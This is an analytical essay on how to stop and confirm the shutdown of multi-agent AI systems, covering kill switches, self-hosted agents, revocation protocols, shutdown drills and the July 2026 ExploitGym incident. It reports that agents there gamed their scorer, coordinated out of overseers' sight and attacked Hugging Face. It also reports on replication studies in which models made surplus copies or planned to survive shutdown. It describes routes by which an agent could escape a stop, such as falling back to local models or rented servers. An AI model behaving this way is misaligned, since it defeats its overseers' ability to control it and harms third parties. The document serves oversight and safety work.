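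Maria cannot tell from A2A whether a company runs a separate instance for each client. A2A requests can include a `tenant` field, but Ghumare describes it as an opaque string with no defined format, which the server uses for routing. Two clients with different values might have separate instances or share one. Maria's company would therefore need to require separation in the contract and ask for evidence of it.

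Agents further down the graph also have to be separate for each client. If C₁ and C₂ both pass work to E, the same conflict arises one level lower, because ending C₁ would not end E, and ending E would interrupt C₂. The company would have to run a separate E for each client, or get whoever runs E to do so.

Credentials tied to a task would help where full separation is too expensive. AGNTCY sketches a credential that names the task, the agents in the chain, the permitted action and the resource, and that expires with the task. Ending Maria's task would end the access C had for it, even if C went on serving Tomas. AGNTCY's identity service does not yet issue such credentials. They would also only limit what C can do for Maria and would not stop C itself.

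Some services can't give each client a separate agent because they have to handle all clients' requests together. An agent that assigns hospital operating theatres has to see every surgeon's requests, or it will book two operations in the same room at the same time. A surgeon can withdraw a request and have it deleted, but the hospital decides whether to shut the agent down.

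## Hosted models, self-hosted models and who can cut them off

Cutting off an agent's model can take much less information than ending its process. To end a process, someone has to find it, and to end C, Maria has to find the right person at another company. An agent that depends on a hosted model, however, has to send the provider a request before every new step. If the provider refuses those requests, the agent can't decide what to do next, no matter who started it or how far down the tree it is.

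A and B both call their model through Maria's account. If the provider closes the account, both halt. If B had started twenty more agents on the same account without telling anyone, they would halt too. The provider needs neither a list of the agents nor their cooperation, because they all depend on the account.

Closing Maria's account does not stop C, which may well run on the same provider's model but reaches it through the other company's account. If Maria uses her account for unrelated agents, closing it stops them too. She could give each job its own key and withdraw only one, but an agent that found another of her keys could then switch to it.

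A simple condition covers these cases. Call a model, together with the account or machine through which an agent can use it, a route, and let M(x) be the set of all routes open to agent x. If someone blocks a set of routes Z, then x can get no further output from any model exactly when

M(x) ⊆ Z,

which means that Z includes every route x has. For A, M(A) might contain only the hosted model on Maria's account. For D, it contains the open-weight model on the rented server, which no provider can block. Nobody needs the spawn graph to apply this condition, but somebody does need to know all the routes.

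### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a system that applies this method to its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job that uses a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and can cut off the model's output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code asks Control Room for an identifier. If the model will act as an agent, the job needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe enough to run.
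2. The code sends the identifier with each request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and answers the request only if it may.
4. A person or a monitoring system orders a stop, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. The engine refuses further requests that carry the identifier.

OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers' code is scattered across many projects and changes often, whereas all requests for model output pass through a few uniform programs. This also makes the check more independent of the agent, because an agent that had rewritten its harness to ignore stop orders would still have to request its next step from the engine.

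If all the agents in a job use the job's identifier, one order stops them all, including any that nobody knew about. The weak point is the first step, when the job's own code requests the identifier. If an agent could register a second job under the same safety case, stopping the first job would not stop the second, and an operator would have to find the second job's identifier too.

The job's code keeps running after the stop, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). Any program that an agent had already launched, such as a script that copies files, would presumably keep running too. An operator may still need to end these processes.

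OpenAI says a job can make progress for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives an order to stop it. The delay comes from caching, as it does with services that reuse the result of a token check. A stopped job can keep getting answers until its saved permission expires. An agent that takes a step every five seconds could take seven more steps in that time. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

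The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. If a monitor took ten minutes to raise an alarm and a person took two more to respond, the 35 seconds would be less than 5 percent of the total. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI speeds up detection by having a second model watch the training of every frontier model. This second model can order a stop itself. OpenAI credits it with detecting a September 2026 incident in which a model in training contacted an outside chatbot.

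Control Room also fails closed, meaning that if the service goes down, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers. An attacker therefore can't keep an agent running by crashing the service, although a crash would also halt everyone else's research. The Insider reports that this applied first to research on frontier models and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also keeps checking for models started outside the system. Such a model would be much like D, except that it would run on OpenAI's own chips.

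These claims come from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company has published no independent test results and no figures for how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms. The system covers only research. OpenAI has separate ways to take down the models it serves to customers, so it would not use Control Room to stop A.

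A cruder version of the same method needs no job identifiers. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused every frontier model run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the runs one by one and let some resume under new controls. Nobody had to work out in advance which runs were dangerous, but the pause also held up harmless ones.

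### CrowdStrike's gateway block

Most companies that use agents don't run the models themselves, so they can't put a check in the inference engine. They can instead put one in a gateway, a server that passes a company's requests to outside AI models and can inspect or refuse them. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike introduced the AI Kill Switch, which it describes as "quick control over AI model access" (CrowdStrike, 2026).

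CrowdStrike's press release says that an authorised administrator can stop a running agent, prevent it from launching again on chosen machines and cut off its access to the corporate network, and that the product logs each action. But it also says that the stop works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning the computer the agent runs on. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) explains that the control available at launch blocks an agent's route to its models through CrowdStrike's gateway or a connected one from another vendor. CrowdStrike had given no date for ending agents on the endpoint, and it was still developing the wider controls for cloud services, identities and browsers.

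At launch, the block could leave the agent's process and any programs it had started running on an employee's laptop, with the agent still logged in to its accounts. The block also works only if the agent uses the gateway. CrowdStrike describes the gateway as covering "supported AI models and services", so an agent that calls some other model directly may get around it. Local models are a bigger gap. CrowdStrike warns that tools which watch only the network "go blind" once an agent runs an open-weight model on its own machine. CrowdStrike uses this point to sell its endpoint software, but it is correct, since there are no requests to a provider for a gateway to block. Endpoint software would close the gap only on machines where it is installed, which would probably not include a server that B had rented.

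An administrator also has to know which agent to block. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that a kill switch doesn't help you decide when to use it. He thinks the hard part is identifying the right agent in time and proving afterwards what it did. In a tree of agents, blocking A alone may leave B working if B has its own identity at the gateway.

Other vendors sell similar products. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, a product from Straiker can also revoke an agent's access to tools and data, and one from Trust3 AI can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold. An automatic trigger saves time but can stop an agent that has done nothing wrong.

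### What changes with agent D

D's model and the harness that calls it both run on the server that B rented, so D's requests to its model never leave the machine. The organisation that published the model could remove the files from its website or change the licence, but neither would affect a copy that B had already downloaded.

Four ways to stop or disable D remain.

| Stop path | Who can use it | What they need to know | Main weakness |
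|---|---|---|---|
| The host turns off the server | Staff of the hosting company | Which server it is | They may want proof before they act |
| Someone disconnects the server | The host or a network operator | The server's address | D can keep working on files it already has |
| Someone stops the payments | The cardholder or the bank | Which charge pays for D | D may have days or weeks of credit left |
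| The account holder deletes the server | Anyone who can log in to the rental account | The login details | B may have the only password |

The host has the most direct control, but whether D stays stopped depends on how the host turns the server off. A server that is only switched off usually keeps its disk, so anyone with access to the rental account may be able to switch it on again with D's files intact. To stop D for good, the host would also have to lock the account and delete or isolate any saved images of the server. An investigator who wants to keep one copy should store it somewhere that can't start it.

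Disconnecting the server leaves D live but can still prevent most of the harm, because D could not send messages, make purchases or rent more servers unless the connection came back.

Stopping the payments works more slowly, and how slowly depends on how much D costs and earns. Suppose that D has a balance of S dollars and has made copies of itself, so that N agents share the money. Each costs c dollars an hour to run and earns r dollars an hour. If c is greater than r, the money lasts for

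T = S / [N(c − r)] hours.

With $720 and a server that costs $2 an hour, a single agent that earns nothing can run for 360 hours, or 15 days. Ten such agents, each on its own server, would use up the same balance in a day and a half. A single agent that earns $1.50 an hour lasts 60 days, and one that earns $2 or more never runs out of money. Cancelling the card prevents new payments into the balance, but does little to stop an agent that earns enough to cover its server. Until an agent earns that much, its budget is a stop path that works without anyone's attention, provided that the host cuts off customers who can't pay.

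Larger models have fewer possible hosts. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, too much for one of the 80-gigabyte chips common in data centres. A model with 14 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 7 gigabytes and can run on many home computers. Hosting companies are therefore a fairly good stop path for the largest models, since few people own machines that can run them, but a poor one for small models, because D could be running on somebody's home computer.

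Even if D is on a rented server, its host may not recognise it. From outside, an agent running a model for itself can look much like a company serving one to customers, because both keep a graphics chip busy and exchange data with other machines. A host would usually have no reason to look more closely without a complaint, a failed payment or a tip from someone like Maria.

### Trees with both kinds of model

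Suppose the provider closes Maria's account. A halts, but D keeps running. D can work through all its tasks if A had given it a complete list, but if it was asking A for instructions after each task, it finishes the current one and waits. D is still live while it waits, and a message from A could get it working again if Maria reopened her account the next day.

D might also depend on A's model for the hardest decisions. Some systems use a strong hosted model to plan and a cheaper local one to carry out the steps. If D loses the planner, it may stop with an error, or its own model may take over the planning and do it badly. A worse planner isn't necessarily safer. For example, it might misread the first confirmation of a payment and send the same payment several times.

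Starting D could also make B harder to stop. D's server can answer requests from other machines, so B could send its own requests there if Maria's account stopped working. Closing the account would then block only one of B's two routes to a model.

B can move from a hosted model to a local one without trying to escape. Developers may end a chain of fallback models with one on the user's computer so that the agent can keep working during an outage. If the hosted model fails, the harness sends the same conversation to the local model, and the agent continues with the same tools, files and credentials.

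A harness may not distinguish an outage from a deliberate block, so Maria's attempt to stop B could turn it from a hosted agent into a self-hosted one. The provider could then no longer monitor B or block it again. Some harnesses could also be set to switch models when the hosted one declines a request. If the hosted model declined to write malicious code, the harness would pass the job to a model that might write it.

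Providers could reduce this risk by returning a distinct error that means an authorised person has stopped the agent, and developers could write harnesses that treat this error as final. But this works only if the harness follows that rule, and an agent that can edit its own settings could remove it. It's more dependable for Maria to shut down any local model and block access to other models before she cuts off the hosted one. She could check in advance whether this is necessary by withdrawing the hosted key during a rehearsal and seeing which agents keep running.

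A fallback to a local model can still be the right choice. If an agent watches for faults in a hospital's cooling system, the hospital may worry more about an outage than about being unable to stop the agent quickly. It could keep the local model on a machine that its own staff can switch off, so they can stop the agent without relying on the provider.

### How capable D could be

D can be only as capable as the open-weight model it runs. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its index of benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In late 2024, it had used other methods and estimated a lag of about a year. The two estimates measured different things, so they don't show that the gap shrank by nine months. Benchmark scores may also overstate how well a model handles long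 tasks on its own.

The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so a cheap D would be further behind. Epoch also estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If these gaps have stayed roughly the same, D could now do about what the leading hosted agents could do a few months to a year ago, depending on how much B spent.

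A lag of that size gives only temporary protection. If a hosted model can set up and maintain a server today, an open-weight model will probably be able to do so within about a year, and nobody can then withdraw that ability from people who have downloaded the model. D also lacks the safeguards a provider adds to a hosted model, such as monitoring for misuse, unless whoever set up the server added similar ones.

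### What replication tests have found

Several research groups have tested whether agents can set up new copies of themselves. These tests are relevant to D, although B did something easier. B could download a different model that anyone may use, so it did not have to steal its own model's weights from a provider.

Two early studies of self-replication came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues gave agents access to a command line and told them to replicate. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of the agent was running at the end. An agent based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50 percent of trials, and one based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B in 90 percent. In March 2025, the group reported that 11 of 32 AI systems had replicated. One of the 11 used a model with only 14 billion parameters,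 small enough to run on a personal computer. The researchers also described trials in which a system made a plan to survive a shutdown command.

These models were weak by current standards, so replication in this narrow sense has not been difficult for some time. But the agents in these tests had access to their own weights and to suitable computers, and copying files and starting a program are ordinary tasks for a coding agent. The agents didn't have to find money, open an account with a hosting company or keep the copy running for weeks while somebody tried to remove it.

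The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, designed *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, April 2025) to measure whether models can replicate themselves. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover four parts of replication: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing the model on new computers, and staying there. The researchers tested five models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating by itself. The models could rent cloud servers and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up agents that would keep running reliably.

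The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of them when the researchers counted only the hardest versions. These scores count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

The chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts reaches 50 percent when the chance of success on each attempt is only about 6.7 percent. Ten attempts are reasonable for measuring whether a model has an ability at all. In practice, though, a cloud company might block the tenth attempt to open an account under a false name after nine have failed.

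Succeeding at separate steps also doesn't guarantee success on the whole task. If an agent succeeds at each of five consecutive steps 80 percent of the time, it completes all five only about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). This is a rough estimate, because an agent that can recover from its mistakes will do better.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that the best models' success rate on its replication tests rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. The tests simplified what an agent would face outside the laboratory. They also predate the models of late 2026, which may succeed where earlier models failed, so the success rates are better read as a minimum for what current models can do.

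These tests mainly measure whether agents can replicate when told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether they would do so without an instruction. The researchers gave agents realistic jobs, such as adding or removing copies of a service as demand changed, and put some of them under pressure, including the threat of termination. They counted how often an agent made more copies than the job required. More than half of the 21 models showed a marked tendency to do so. Making too many copies in a test is very different from hiding on a rented server, but it is relevant to B, which may have started D only because an extra agent seemed useful for its task. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added a replication scenario with limited resources, a condition that D would also face.

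The remaining obstacles are mostly outside the computer. A new agent needs a server for as long as it runs, money to pay for it, and often an account that passes an identity check. Each of these also gives someone a chance to stop the agent, because a host that has checked a customer's identity knows whom to contact, and a payment leaves a record.

An agent can skip much of this if a human helps it or is careless. If A has access to Maria's cloud account, B doesn't need a false identity or its own money, because Maria has already passed the checks and her card pays the bill. This makes D much easier to create, but also easier to stop, since the server appears in Maria's account and she can delete it unless B has locked her out. If B instead rents the server under a stranger's name with money it has earned, it has to overcome the obstacles that models struggled with most in the 2025 tests.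 If it succeeds, Maria has no account to log in to and no charge to cancel, so she needs the host's help to stop D.

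## Confirming that nothing is still running

Suppose Maria has cancelled A, revoked its tokens and watched its process exit. She still can't conclude that the tree has stopped, because A may have left something behind that acts later or restarts an agent. Until she knows whether the stop worked, she can't tell whether to keep searching.

### What an agent can leave behind

A late effect is an action that happens after a stop because of something the agent set up beforehand.

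| What A left behind | What may happen later |
|---|---|
| A message in a queue | Another program reads it and does the work |
| A scheduled job | It runs at its set time and may start a new agent |
| A callback, an address for another service to contact | An outside event triggers a request, which wakes an agent |
| A reservation | Another program confirms it, and it becomes a purchase |
| A retry | A program treats a failed request as a fault and sends it again |

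In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang give an example in which every check Maria has made would pass, yet work could still continue. An agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then sends a cancellation, gets a successful reply, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But the queue had already accepted the message, so a worker program elsewhere can still read it and confirm the reservation.

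Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, is complete or can still be stopped. The article also cites August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which warns that ending an agent's own processes may not be enough. Operators may also need to restrict network access and cut the agent's links to the machines that run its model.

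Termination reachability allows a late payment to go through, but not a scheduled job that starts B again.

### Two idle machines and a message between them

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of Maria's problem, called termination detection, since about 1980. Several processes on different machines work on a job by sending each other messages, and someone wants to know when the whole job has finished. *A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms* (Matocha and Camp, 1998) gives the usual rules, under which each process is either active or passive. Only an active process can send a message that is part of the job, and a passive process can become active only by receiving one.

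Asking every process whether it is idle doesn't work. Suppose that A and B run on different machines:

- At 5:00:00, B reports that it is idle.
- At 5:00:01, A sends B a message.
- At 5:00:02, A finishes its work and reports that it is idle.
- At 5:00:03, the message reaches B, which starts working again.

Both reports were true, and both agents were idle at 5:00:02. But the job had not finished, because a message was still in transit between them. A job has finished only when every process is idle and no messages are in transit.

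Chandy's *Termination Detection* describes a way to check both conditions by counting messages. Whenever a process becomes idle, it sends an observer a count of the messages it has sent and received on each of its channels. The observer keeps the latest report from each process and declares the job finished when the numbers sent and received match on every channel. In the example, A reports one message sent to B, but B has reported none received, so the observer keeps waiting.

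Comparing the counts works even though the reports arrive at different times. Suppose the counts matched but a message had woken some process since its latest report, and consider the first process this happened to. The sender had not woken since its own report, so it must have sent the message before that report and counted it. The receiver reported before the message arrived, so its report did not count the message. The counts would therefore differ, which contradicts the assumption.

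Real agents break the rule that only a message can wake an idle agent, because a timer can wake one too. An observer could allow for this by treating each pending timer as a message that the agent has sent to itself but not yet received. The scheduler would then have to report its pending jobs, just as the agents report their messages.

### The Dijkstra-Scholten method

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) found a way for the process that started a job to detect, without a separate observer, that everything below it has finished. A process must return exactly one signal for each message that hands it work. It must hold back at least one of these signals while it still has work to do or is waiting for signals from others. A connection's deficit is the number of messages sent along it minus the number of signals returned.

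Take a tree of three processes, in which Maria's harness starts A and A starts B:

| Event | Deficit between harness and A | Deficit between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| The harness gives A a task | 1 | 0 |
| A gives B a subtask | 1 | 1 |
| A finishes its own work but has to wait for B | 1 | 1 |
| B finishes and signals A | 1 | 0 |
| A signals the harness | 0 | 0 |

The deficit between A and B rises to 1 as soon as A sends the subtask, even if the message takes an hour to arrive. A therefore can't signal the harness while the message is in transit, which prevents the mistake in the earlier example. When the harness has received a signal for every message it sent, the job has finished.

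The method also works when a process receives work from several others, provided it saves its last signal for the process that first gave it work. This ensures that a chain of unfinished processes always connects the root to every process that is still busy. Dijkstra and Scholten proved that the root will eventually detect that a job has finished, and will never conclude this too early.

Both proofs assume that every process follows the rules. If B crashes without signalling, A waits forever, so the harness gets no answer rather than a wrong one. If B signals A but keeps working, the harness may wrongly conclude that everything has finished. It is safer for the harness to send the signals for the agents, based on what their processes are actually doing.

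An abrupt stop also disrupts the record. If Maria kills A before B has finished, nothing is left to receive B's signal and pass it on to the harness. Matocha and Camp use the term "parental responsibility" for methods that rely on the parent agent in this way. To prevent the problem, the harness would have to take over A's records before killing A.

### Checking that nobody can still act on Maria's authority

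Termination detection shows when a job has finished, but C may never finish because it also works for Tomas. Zhu and Wang therefore ask whether anything can still use Maria's withdrawn authority to take a new action at any service on an agreed list. If nothing can, the tree has reached what they call root-scoped quiescence, where the root is Maria's authority.

Their protocol, published in September 2026, works roughly as follows:

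1. **Retire the current authority.** A central ledger gives Maria's authority a version number, say 7. When she orders a shutdown, the ledger retires version 7 and freezes two lists: the services to check and the messages that agents have already sent under that version.
2. **Block new grants.** From then on, nobody can use version 7 to create, pass on or widen a permission. Version 8 gives the agents nothing until Maria approves a new grant.
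3. **Place a barrier at each service.** Each service on the list starts refusing any new action that relies on version 7, including actions that an agent scheduled earlier.
4. **Account for every item and message.** Each service finds the tasks, credentials, timers and reservations that depend on version 7. It has to close each one or show that it can continue on someone else's authority. For every message in transit, there has to be a record that the receiver accepted it, a barrier blocked it or it expired.
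5. **Combine signed reports.** Each service signs a report of what it found, and a separate program checks that the reports cover the whole list and agree with each other.

The barriers are needed because retiring version 7 in the ledger doesn't instantly change what a bank or a queue will accept. Suppose the ledger retires it at noon and the bank's barrier takes effect two seconds later. If the bank accepts one of A's scheduled payments in between, the payment goes ahead, but the bank has to issue a receipt for it once the barrier is in place. The bank refuses any payment that arrives after the barrier. It uses the order of entries in its own log to decide which came first, so its clock doesn't have to agree with the ledger's.

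Each message also needs its own identifier. If the services reported only totals, a duplicate could offset a lost message and the totals would still match.

### Three verdicts

The protocol can return three verdicts, which Zhu and Wang call Quiescent, Not-Quiescent and Indeterminate:

| Verdict | Evidence | What Maria should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Every service on the list has a barrier and has accounted for everything | Rely on it for those services |
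| Not stopped | There is a known task, message or action that still depends on the old authority | Deal with that item |
| Cannot be determined | Nothing is known to be active, but a report is missing, out of date or contradictory | Get the missing evidence or isolate the service |

If one service reports a live task and another reports nothing, the verdict is "not stopped", because one known live task is enough to establish that.

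A timeout can't change either of the other verdicts to "stopped". Suppose Maria orders the shutdown at 5 p.m., and A has scheduled a job for midnight on a service that doesn't answer. Ten minutes of silence would look the same whether or not the job existed. The protocol also doesn't accept repeated attempts, a majority vote or an agent's own assurance as proof.

Unlike a timeout, which only measures how long someone has waited, an enforced expiry is evidence that a reservation is closed. If a service will definitely refuse a reservation after 6:00, the reservation is closed at 6:00 even if nobody has sent a message about it.

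Because of this strictness, Maria may never get a final answer. If a service goes out of business without submitting a report, the verdict stays at "cannot be determined". She can still isolate whatever she can't check. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar in July 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. When it noticed unusual data transfers during a test of AI agents, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

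### What the tests showed

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases in a local simulation. The central comparison used the same kind of late action each time. A worker program had already scheduled the action when someone intervened. The program acknowledged a cancellation, then tried to carry out the action.

| Intervention | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | The service accepted the late action |
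| Cancellation, with the root's authority retired | 1 | The service accepted the late action |
| Cancellation, with the authority retired and a barrier in place | 2 | The service refused it |

The service also refused the action in two harder cases. In one, the ledger restarted after the barrier was in place. In the other, a program tried to act on a copy of the ledger it had loaded before the shutdown. Without these refusals, a crash or an outdated copy could restore the retired authority.

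In other cases, the verdict was "not stopped" when the simulation left a task open or a message in transit, and "cannot be determined" when a service could not report or had no barrier. All 17 cases ended as the researchers had expected. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified and resealed to look genuine.

These results show that the barrier blocks the late action, since nothing else in the comparison differed. But the researchers wrote both the cases and the expected answers, and the simulation contacted no real bank, queue or agent service. The tests therefore don't show how hard it would be to add barriers to existing services, or how often operators would get a definite answer. The tests also didn't measure process exit or token revocation as separate interventions. Zhu and Wang rule those out by argument instead.

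The broader guarantee comes from a mathematical proof, which assumes that the list of services is complete, that every protected action passes through a barrier, and that the services' reports are accurate. A signature proves who sent a report but not that the report is true. The guarantee doesn't cover actions at services that aren't on the list, and it doesn't undo anything a service accepted before its barrier.

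### Agents C and D

A2A's reply to a cancel request is not enough to confirm that C has stopped working for Maria. Under Zhu and Wang's scheme, the other company would also have to show that her task had ended or that a barrier now blocks it, and account for any work C had passed on. If C had given part of the subtask to E at a third company, that company would have to report too. Until this evidence is provided, the verdict on Maria's tree is "cannot be determined", even if C has stopped. The verdict can then be "stopped" even if C is still running for Tomas.

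D is harder to check because its server doesn't report to anyone. Zhu and Wang prove that no amount of cleverness in the checking program can solve this. Imagine two possible situations:

- D has nothing left to do.
- D has a delayed job that will use Maria's authority tomorrow.

If the server provides no list of jobs and no barrier, Maria has the same evidence whether D has a delayed job or has nothing left to do. A checking program must therefore declare the tree stopped with the same probability, p, in both cases. If D has a delayed job, the program is wrong with probability p. If D has nothing left to do, the program fails to give the correct answer with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so a program that never gives a false all-clear (p = 0) can never confirm that the tree has stopped, and should report "cannot be determined".

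The verdict could change if the hosting company confirmed that it had shut down D's server and locked the rental account. Maria would still have to check for messages that D had sent to other services before the shutdown. If D's delayed job needed a particular bank, a barrier at that bank would also block the job, even if D kept running.

All this assumes that Maria knows about D. If she doesn't, D's server won't be on the list, and the protocol might return "stopped" while D is still running. That verdict could be correct under the protocol's definition of "stopped", since the barriers would keep D from using Maria's authority at every listed service. But confirming that D has stopped running requires evidence from its server or from whoever controls it.

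### Shutdown drills

Maria can find many of these gaps before an emergency by rehearsing a stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for "stand-down drills", in which an organisation tells agents to stop and then checks that they have lost their access and are doing nothing. It argues that the drills should take place while the agents are working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what they do together.

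In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a drill for network operators. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a notification to a supplier and an update to a customer's account. While both are still queued, someone withdraws the agent's permission. The operator then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the child tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened. Tsipursky warns that a green light on a dashboard is not enough evidence.

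Maria could adapt this to her own tree by planting some leftovers:

- a queued message for another program to read after the stop
- a scheduled job set for 20 minutes later
- a harmless subtask for C, with the other company's agreement
- a test agent on a rented server, to stand in for D

Each would try to add one entry to a log that the agents can't edit. If any entry appeared after the stop deadline, the drill would have failed. Maria would have to watch the log until after the last scheduled time, because a ten-minute drill would miss the job set for 20 minutes later.

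A drill can also test the services' reports, because Maria knows what she planted. If a queue reports that it is empty while her message is still in it, she shouldn't rely on its reports in a real emergency.

One successful drill is weak evidence, though. Suppose that a stop fails one time in 20 because of an awkward coincidence of timing. The chance of passing 20 independent drills in a row is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent.

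Maria would need about 300 drills without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, since 0.99ⁿ falls below 0.05 at about n = 300. She could run that many automated tests on her own computer, but probably not that many drills involving another company's staff.

US agencies have started to recommend such checks. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include running drills, using independent auditors and mapping "persistence" mechanisms, such as code that relaunches itself or reopens access later. Such a map would help Maria decide which mechanisms to plant in a drill. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, after an incident, operators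 should also check that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents.

Drill results can quickly go out of date, because a new tool or supplier may add another place where work can be queued. California's governor issued an order in September 2026 asking for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for the most advanced AI models. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports that the order calls for ongoing independent checks of how well these mechanisms work.

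Drills also can't find an agent that nobody thought to look for. The test server in Maria's drill shows whether her team can stop an agent like D once they know about it. To find the real D, they would have to look for traces outside the harness's records, such as an unexplained charge on her card or network traffic to an unfamiliar server. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the US agencies advise teams to search for anything a stopped agent may have left behind to get back in. They also advise disabling every key it could have used and rebuilding the affected systems from verified copies. Rebuilding can remove leftovers the search missed, but only on the machines the team rebuilds.

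## The accountable human at the root

A drill can show that a stop works once somebody orders it, but in a real emergency a particular person has to give the order. Shavit and colleagues want at least one "human entity" to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, but they count a corporation as a human entity. A corporation can pay damages, but it can't switch off D in the middle of the night unless someone on its staff has that job.

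### What the person needs

A stop path should lead to a named person or, better, to an office that always has somebody on duty. That person needs permission to stop the agent without first asking a manager. They also need technical access, which means a working login and enough practice to use it under pressure. Permission and access together make up the authority condition.

The person also has to know that there is something to stop. An alert about unusual network traffic may reach the right person without identifying agents as the cause. Finally, the person has to be willing to act. Staff have a good reason to wait if their company blames them for interrupting an expensive job but never for letting one continue.

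Termination reachability doesn't require the human to have the knowledge or willingness to stop the agents. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of how much can go wrong without them.

### How the July 2026 agents started

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers began launching large experiments on 7 July, with tens of thousands of agents running in parallel. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. Each agent had its own task and budget, and some budgets were large enough to last several days. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

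About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, and they were trying to learn how to fool the program that scored them. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

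Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them, but it set the scope, could redact non-public information and gave them free use of its models. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators' counts are therefore good estimates, but their account of what the agents in the attack were trying to do is less certain.

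### Who knew, and when

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates below. The times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
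| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised a shared service, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stopped running at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access |
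| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack and blocked new ExploitGym runs |

Two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff therefore had a warning and had considered stopping a run. They had access to the runs throughout. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board on 5 and 6 July, or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Another team had noticed the board in May.

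Shavit and colleagues hoped that several parties could stop an agent. Here, one company developed the model, built the system around it and launched the agents. Hugging Face was the only outside party that acted during the attack, and it had no way to stop the agents.

### What ended the attack

Most of the attack ended without any known order to stop it. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once. By early that day, all eleven agents the investigators had identified as the main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process probably killed the agents, because so many stopped together and none had discussed a shared time when their budgets would run out. They did not check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this.

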